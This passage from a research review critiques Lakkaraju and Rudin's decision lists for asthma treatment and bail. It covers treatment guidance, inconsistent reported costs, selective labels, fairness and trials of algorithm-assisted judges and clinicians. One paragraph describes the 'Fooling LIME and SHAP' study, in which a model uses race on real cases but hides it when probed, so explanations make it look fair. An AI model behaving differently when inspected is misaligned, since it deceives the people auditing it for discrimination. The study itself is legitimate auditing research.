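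Medical advice has since moved away from that kind of treatment. In 2019 the Global Initiative for Asthma, an international body that publishes widely used guidance, stopped recommending short-acting relievers alone for adults and adolescents. These drugs open the airways for a few hours but don't treat the underlying inflammation, and patients who rely on them remain at risk of severe attacks. The organization now recommends an inhaled corticosteroid, which reduces inflammation. Patients can take it every day, or use an inhaler that combines it with the fast-acting drug formoterol when they have symptoms. Its later guidance, including the 2025 edition, has kept this advice.

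Lakkaraju and Rudin don't name the drugs in their data. If "quick relief" means a short-acting reliever alone, CITR gives about 64% of patients a treatment that the guidance now advises against for most of them. The guidance changed two years after the paper appeared, so this wasn't an oversight, but a clinic couldn't use the list today. Relabeling the treatments wouldn't fix the problem, because the combined inhaler works as both a reliever and a controller, so it fits neither category, and records of patients who never used it can't show how well they would have done on it.

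### Do the tables fit together?

Some of the results in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes using Markov Decision Processes* agree with the paper's printed lists and costs. For example, OWL uses every characteristic, and its assessment costs of 28 and 25 equal the total cost of assessing all the characteristics.

CITR's own costs are harder to explain. Its assessment costs on the two datasets are 8.88 and 13.87, against a tuning limit of 4, and its average treatment cost for bail is 31.09, against a limit of 30. Small differences between the tuning data and the test data would be normal, but the assessment costs are more than two and three times the limit. The printed asthma list could not have met the assessment limit, because its first rule alone costs 6.

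The bail figure is also too high for the printed bail list. Lakkaraju and Rudin report that the checks on personal information, which begin with rule 5, apply to only 21.23% of defendants. Everyone else leaves the list at a cost of 5 or less, and nobody's cost exceeds 11. The average can therefore be at most

$$0.7877 \times 5 + 0.2123 \times 11 \approx 6.3,$$

well below the reported 8.88. The reported number of characteristics per defendant has the same problem, at 6.38 when the printed list allows an average of at most about 5.6.

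For asthma, the reported average cost is 13.87, but if 8.23% of patients reach rule 5 at a cost of 20 and everyone else costs at most 13, the average can't exceed 13.6. The gap is small, but it would be larger if any patients left at rules 1 to 3, where the cost is only 6 or 9. If 8.23% is instead the share who take the test, more patients could reach rule 5 and the average could be higher.

One possible explanation is that the results are averages over ten lists, one from each round of cross-validation, while the paper prints only one. But the reported list lengths are all whole numbers, which would be unusual for averages unless they were rounded. Or the code may have counted a characteristic's cost each time it appeared, as the printed search reward does. The bail average could then be as high as 10.5, which would allow 8.88. The paper doesn't include enough detail to tell which explanation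 is right. If the code overcounted IPTL's costs in the same way, CITR could still have the lower cost, but the size of the difference would be uncertain.

Two other figures look odd. The two versions of OWL use different mathematical forms, yet their asthma results are identical to two decimal places, while their bail results differ. They may have made the same recommendations for asthma, or someone may have copied a row. The judges' average of 69.37 implies that at least 31% of defendants missed court or committed a crime, and the share is that low only if every failure was a violent crime. If the three kinds of failure were equally common, it would be 46%.

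### Why bail is hard to evaluate

Both treatments in the bail data are forms of release, so the decision list can recommend how to release a defendant but not whom to detain. Lakkaraju and Rudin nevertheless introduce the bail problem as a choice between the risk of releasing a defendant and the harm of keeping them in jail.

Bond blurs this distinction. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or doesn't. A defendant who can't pay stays in jail. If the records cover only people who got out, they contain information about how defendants behaved after posting bond, but little about people who couldn't afford it. A list that recommends "conditions or bond" for someone who can't pay may in practice be recommending jail.

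Lakkaraju and four co-authors named the wider problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). We only learn whether a defendant would return to court if a judge releases them, and judges don't release people at random. This makes it difficult to compare the judges with an algorithm that would release different people. Lakkaraju's thesis lists this among the basic obstacles to using machine learning for such decisions.

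*The Selective Labels Problem* offers a remedy called contraction, which uses differences in judges' leniency to avoid guessing what detained defendants would have done. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them fail to appear. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80 of 100, and 12 fail to appear. To compare an algorithm with the stricter judge, researchers have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The outcomes of the other 80 are known because the lenient judge released them all. If eight of the ten were among the 15 who failed to appear, seven failures remain, compared with the stricter judge's 12.

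*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic that relies on nearly random assignment of cases and on differences in leniency. Contraction also can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues handle the missing outcomes by calculating a range, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. If an algorithm would release 10% of defendants whom judges detained, anywhere from none to all of them might fail, so its failure rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points. Data from a randomized trial of two human-run systems, one with AI advice and one without, can narrow the range further than contraction's comparison with a single lenient system. Filling in a single answer requires more assumptions, and *Confronting Label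 Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that nobody can verify them.

Lakkaraju was also working on a study that addressed detention directly, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). It used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to help evaluate an algorithm that predicts defendants' behavior. In a simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% without raising crime. These results support the idea that algorithms can improve on judges' predictions, but they don't show that CITR's short list can, because the list is for a different decision and its test was weaker.

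Contraction wouldn't apply directly to CITR's data, which contain no decisions to detain. A similar comparison might work between judges who often impose conditions and judges who rarely do, but it would require knowing which judge handled each case, and the paper doesn't list that information.

It is also unclear where the bail records came from. The published paper cites an article by Williams (2016), *From bail to jail*, which a library catalogue links to data from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. In its *Data Advisory* of March 2010, the bureau warned that its series on felony defendants cannot show whether one form of pretrial release works better than another, partly because it lacks facts such as income, drug history and mental health. Lakkaraju and Rudin may have used other data, since their records include drug tests and mental illness and their list has rules for misdemeanors.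 Whichever data they used, one of the bureau's warnings is relevant. Its series couldn't separate intensive monitoring from looser conditions, and the paper's category of conditional release likewise covers both posting bond and checking in with the police. If those work differently, a judge can't tell from a single average for "conditions" which one to impose.

### Gender, marital status and rent

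The first rule of the bail list applies only to women, but the later rules give most similar men the same treatment, so the advantage to women is smaller than it looks. If "minor" and "misdemeanor" are separate categories, as the wording suggests, rules 2, 3 and 5 can't apply to a man with a minor charge and no previous offense. He gets conditions only if he has had five or more addresses in the past year and is either under 50 or has a prior arrest.

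Gender therefore mostly affects how much information the court has to collect. Assessing a woman who fits the first rule costs 3 units, while assessing a man under 50 with the same charge and record costs 11. For a court that objects to treating men and women differently, removing gender from the first rule would be a small change. It would lower the assessment cost by one unit for everyone and change the treatment only of some men who had moved often.

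Marital status and rent have a more direct effect. Suppose two 40-year-olds, one single and one married, each face a first misdemeanor charge. Neither has prior arrests or pays rent, and both had one address in the past year. The list gives the single person conditional release and the married person release on recognizance. Paying no rent is also ambiguous, since the person could own a home, live with parents or be homeless. The data record home ownership separately, but the printed list doesn't use it. A bond that a homeowner could easily pay might mean jail for a homeless defendant, yet the paper assigns conditional release the same cost of 40 for everyone.

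Lakkaraju and Rudin don't compare the list's effects across racial groups, and race isn't among the 13 characteristics in their bail data. Leaving race out doesn't ensure equal treatment, because renting and frequent moves may be more common in some groups than in others. Kleinberg and colleagues did compare racial groups, and found that their algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail.

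## Do readable rules help doctors and judges decide, and where did the idea go next?

Lakkaraju and Rudin chose lists over less readable models because they expected doctors and judges to use only a model they could understand. In *AI for High-Stakes Decision-Making*, an undated research summary, Lakkaraju likewise argues that the adoption of AI for such decisions depends heavily on how well people can understand and trust it. Lakkaraju and Rudin didn't test this premise in their 2017 paper. Their experiments compare estimated outcomes, costs and list lengths, and no doctor or judge used a list to decide a case. The estimates also assume that everyone would follow the list exactly.

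Readable rules can also help researchers decide what to study next. *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, 2016), a follow-up to the work behind IPTL, points out that researchers often estimate a regime to generate hypotheses for later studies rather than to dictate treatment. A researcher can read a list, notice a surprising rule and design a trial to test it, even if no clinician ever follows the list.

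Even when doctors and judges understand a rule, they may ignore it, or follow it and decide no better than before.

### A bail rule with two questions

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) also proposed short rules for bail in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, which appeared two months before the AISTATS paper. Their rules are checklists with points. The method selects a few useful characteristics, fits a regression that predicts the outcome, rescales the weights so that the largest is 3, and rounds them to whole numbers. For example, weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 would become 3, 2 and 1.

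The published version, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, has this rule for the risk of missing court:

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

With a cut-off of 3.5, a 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 3 and goes free on recognizance, while a 24-year-old with the same record scores 4 and has to post bail.

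An earlier draft of the rule used five characteristics, including unstable housing, which added 3 points. Jung and colleagues saw that this could harm poorer defendants. After talking to experts in a prosecutor's office, they kept only age and missed court dates. One benefit of readable rules is that people can object to them before anyone uses them. A court could examine the CITR list's question about rent in the same way.

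Jung and colleagues estimated from 165,000 cases involving non-violent offenses that the rule would release 79% of defendants on recognizance, compared with the judges' 69%. The share who missed court would fall from 13.3% to 13.0%. The rule did almost as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees and used all 64 characteristics in the data.

Like Lakkaraju and Rudin, they used recorded outcomes where the rule agreed with the judge and predictions elsewhere. They also checked whether unmeasured confounders might have distorted the result. Some judges had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of their cases, so the estimates for those judges depended mostly on recorded outcomes. The estimated rate of missed court dates was still about 12–14%.

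The rule did better partly because it was consistent. Some judges released about half of their defendants and others more than 90%. Judges also released young defendants who had missed court at least twice about as often as older defendants who had missed it once, although the younger group was a much higher risk.

Judges may already rely on short rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton found that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. But Jung and colleagues' comparison replaces the judge with a rule, so it doesn't measure what a judge would do after reading the rule.

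### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effects of readability directly, in four experiments where 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a model. In the first, some people used a model based on two characteristics, number of bathrooms and floor area, while others used one based on eight. Some could see the formula, and others saw only the predicted price. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons, so differences in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

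People who saw the two-characteristic formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people with the opaque eight-characteristic model did. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because the model alone made better estimates than people using it. Those people still made better estimates than people without a model.

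The researchers also included a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same happened in the second and fourth experiments, but not in the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment was unusual essentially eliminated the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

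Doctors using a decision list may behave differently from members of the public using a regression formula. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), clinicians in a 2024 study by Gombolay and colleagues found decision trees, which are closely related to decision lists, the most explainable of several formats. But a format that clinicians find clear may not help them decide well. A 2020 study by Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, which *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also describes, looked at decisions and found that military officers trained to use short decision rules were as accurate as officers trained in more complex methods.

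A clinic could borrow two precautions from the apartment experiments by asking doctors for their own choice before showing them the list, and by warning them when a patient is unlike most patients in the data.

### Giving judges a score

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in real bail hearings. The assessment is a points system that uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. In even-numbered cases, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the judge a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. The judge decided odd-numbered cases without the printout.

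The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The share of defendants released on a signature bond, the county's name for release on recognizance, was 74.4% with the score and 74.8% without it, according to a reader's calculation from the published counts.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied slightly updated data from the same trial. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 75.5% of cases when the recommendation was available to the judge, and in 69.9% when it wasn't. So the advice had a small influence, but the judge's error rate didn't change. An error means setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no problem if released without it, or releasing someone who then caused one.

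Following the readable score every time would probably have made the judge's decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime. It tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who didn't need it.

In a second trial, in four Utah counties, the same score had a larger effect on decisions. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on 9,855 first arrests. Judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the score and 24% when they did. The score usually favored more lenient decisions than the judges made. Cases in which it favored release but the judge set cash bail made up 52.7% of all cases when judges didn't have the score and 46.1% when they did.

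Whether those extra releases were an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does compared with a new crime. The more weight Imai and colleagues place on the harm of cash bail, the more their results favor giving judges the score. Lakkaraju and Rudin made the same kind of value judgment when they set their treatment costs for bail.

The Utah data are also less likely to have unmeasured confounders than the records in the 2017 paper. The Utah judges decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same information, including police officers' descriptions of the arrests.

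Both trials compare a simple score with no score, so neither shows whether readability itself helps. To test that, a trial would need to give some judges an equally accurate score that they couldn't inspect.

### Giving doctors a recommendation

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with clinicians on how to present advice about treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their model finds similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

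In records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations had a higher estimated value than the original doctors' decisions. But they had a lower estimated value for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and for patients whose reasonable treatment options varied widely, although these differences could have been due to chance. CITR's average outcomes could similarly hide worse advice for the hardest cases.

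The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases. Each physician saw one type of advice on all but one case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| What the physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
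| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice, but physicians made significantly better decisions when shown a single recommendation than when shown a list of options to avoid. They also did far better than if they had followed the recommendation every time, because they often adjusted a poor recommendation slightly to get a better treatment, for instance by changing the amount of fluid. Several wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

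Sivaraman and colleagues didn't vary how readable the model was, so their result is only indirect evidence about decision lists. But it shows that the quality of a recommendation can differ greatly from the quality of the decisions doctors make with it. Doctors who sometimes overrule the asthma list could therefore get better or worse outcomes than those estimated for the list.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy in treating acute respiratory failure from 62% to 50%. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm overall but led clinicians to miss more patients who needed treatment.

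### Readable models or explained ones

After 2017, Rudin and Lakkaraju took different approaches to understanding models. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin argued that important decisions call for models that people can read in full. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a simpler approximation that misrepresents the model in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A doctor can't tell whether a particular patient is one of those cases. Rudin also argued that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful characteristics such as age or past arrests.

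Jung and colleagues' results partly support that second argument. Their two-question bail rule nearly matched a random forest. But across 21 other datasets, simple rules with at most five characteristics averaged 87% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, while random forests averaged 92%. A hospital might reasonably accept a less readable model for a gain of that size. Rudin and colleagues responded to this kind of concern in a 2024 position paper, arguing that noisy data usually allow many models of about equal accuracy, including some simple ones.

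Lakkaraju worked on explaining opaque models. The practical argument for this work is that people need some way to check what such models rely on. Hospitals and courts may already use them, and some tasks, such as reading medical images, are hard to reduce to a short list of rules.

Lakkaraju also studied how explanations can mislead. LIME, a common technique for explaining an opaque model, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. These copies often don't look like real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Lakkaraju and colleagues exploited this by building a model that used race for real defendants but a harmless characteristic for the artificial copies. The resulting explanations could make a discriminatory model look fair. Lakkaraju and colleagues later developed TalkToModel, a system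 that lets people question a model in ordinary language, so that they don't have to rely on one fixed explanation.

Experiments with clinicians give mixed evidence that explanations improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of them did worse. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

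Explanations also don't reliably protect clinicians from a bad model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians and found that when they had been wrong, supporting citations raised the rate at which they adopted correct advice from 34% to 77%. But citations also made physicians who had been right less likely to resist incorrect advice, with the rate falling from 92% to 35%.

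Rudin's approach has this problem too. A doctor can read every line of a decision list and still accept a bad rule because it sounds reasonable. Readability helps more before anyone uses the list, when a hospital can check the whole policy, which an explanation of one prediction doesn't allow.

### Newer ways to choose tests and treatments

Rudin's later work also applied readability to the analysis behind a treatment decision. *Causal Inference for High-Stakes Decisions* (Parikh, 2023), a thesis Rudin co-advised, presents a method that learns which patients are similar enough to compare. Parikh used it to study seizure-like brain activity in critically ill patients, and neurologists checked the analysis by reviewing patients' charts. Such a check might reveal something important that doctors had noticed but the data lacked, which can't be found by reading a finished decision list.

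The idea of paying for information has received less attention. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Balancing utility and cost in dynamic treatment regimes*, cite many papers on treatment costs but call the costs of assessing patients "relatively underexplored." Their introduction doesn't mention Lakkaraju and Rudin's paper, although its objective is similar. For two rounds of treatment, they maximize

$$E\{Y - C_1^{\text{test}} - C_1^{\text{treat}} - C_2^{\text{test}} - C_2^{\text{treat}}\},$$

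where $E$ means the average over patients, $Y$ is the outcome and each $C$ is the cost of the tests or treatment in one round. The costs are in the same units as the outcome, so they already include the trade-off that CITR expresses with weights.

Chen and Zhang's method starts with information that costs almost nothing, such as age. It chooses which tests to order, uses the results to pick a treatment, and repeats both steps after seeing how the patient responds. It learns these choices by working backward. It first estimates the best second treatment for each set of known facts, then the value of ordering more tests before that treatment, and then does the same for the first round.

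Suppose a breathing test costs the equivalent of 2 outcome points. Chen and Zhang's method orders the test for a patient whose expected outcome would rise from 70 to 73 through a better choice of drug, but not for a patient who would gain only 1 point. CITR's asthma list requires spirometry for every patient, so it can't make this distinction. However, Chen and Zhang don't require the result to be a short list, so a doctor may find it harder to see why one patient needs a test and another doesn't.

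In *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models*, Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen (2026) give each patient a separate rule. They train a flexible model, create realistic artificial patients similar to the real one, and fit a few simple formulas to the model's predictions for them. A second component chooses which formula to apply. Making the artificial patients realistic addresses the weakness in LIME that Slack, Lakkaraju and colleagues exploited.

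One of their examples is the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, which the body has to convert into an active form. An earlier study found worse survival both in patients who convert it poorly and in those who convert it unusually fast. A single straight-line formula can't represent this pattern, but separate formulas for different patients can, and so could a decision list with one rule for each extreme.

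Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues used their method to choose breast cancer hormone therapies with less risk of liver damage. The method gives a doctor a readable reason for an individual patient's treatment, but a hospital can't read the complete policy in advance. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies here too. The flexible model also needs every patient characteristic it was built to use, so the method doesn't reduce testing.

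Some researchers still want one readable rule for everyone. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective*, learn a short formula and apply it to migraine data. They repeat the premise that doctors and patients might hesitate to accept recommendations they can't understand, and test the method with simulations. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) uses a language model to help write clinical rules that people can validate and revise as separate versions. That could help with a list like CITR's, which fell behind medical guidance within two years.

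### Has anyone used the lists?

There is no documented use of the 2017 paper's asthma or bail list in a clinic or court. In the research summary, Lakkaraju reports that the Montgomery school district used "our frameworks" to identify students at risk, and that some courts and insurance companies were drawing on the group's algorithms, results and insights. But the summary covers more than the 2017 paper, and Lakkaraju doesn't name the courts or say which algorithms they used. The summary also describes a simulation with 758,000 New York defendants, which comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' study and used a different algorithm.

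By contrast, dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, according to Imai and colleagues. It is as readable as a decision list, but a foundation paid for its development, and court staff can calculate it from age and criminal records without interviewing the defendant.
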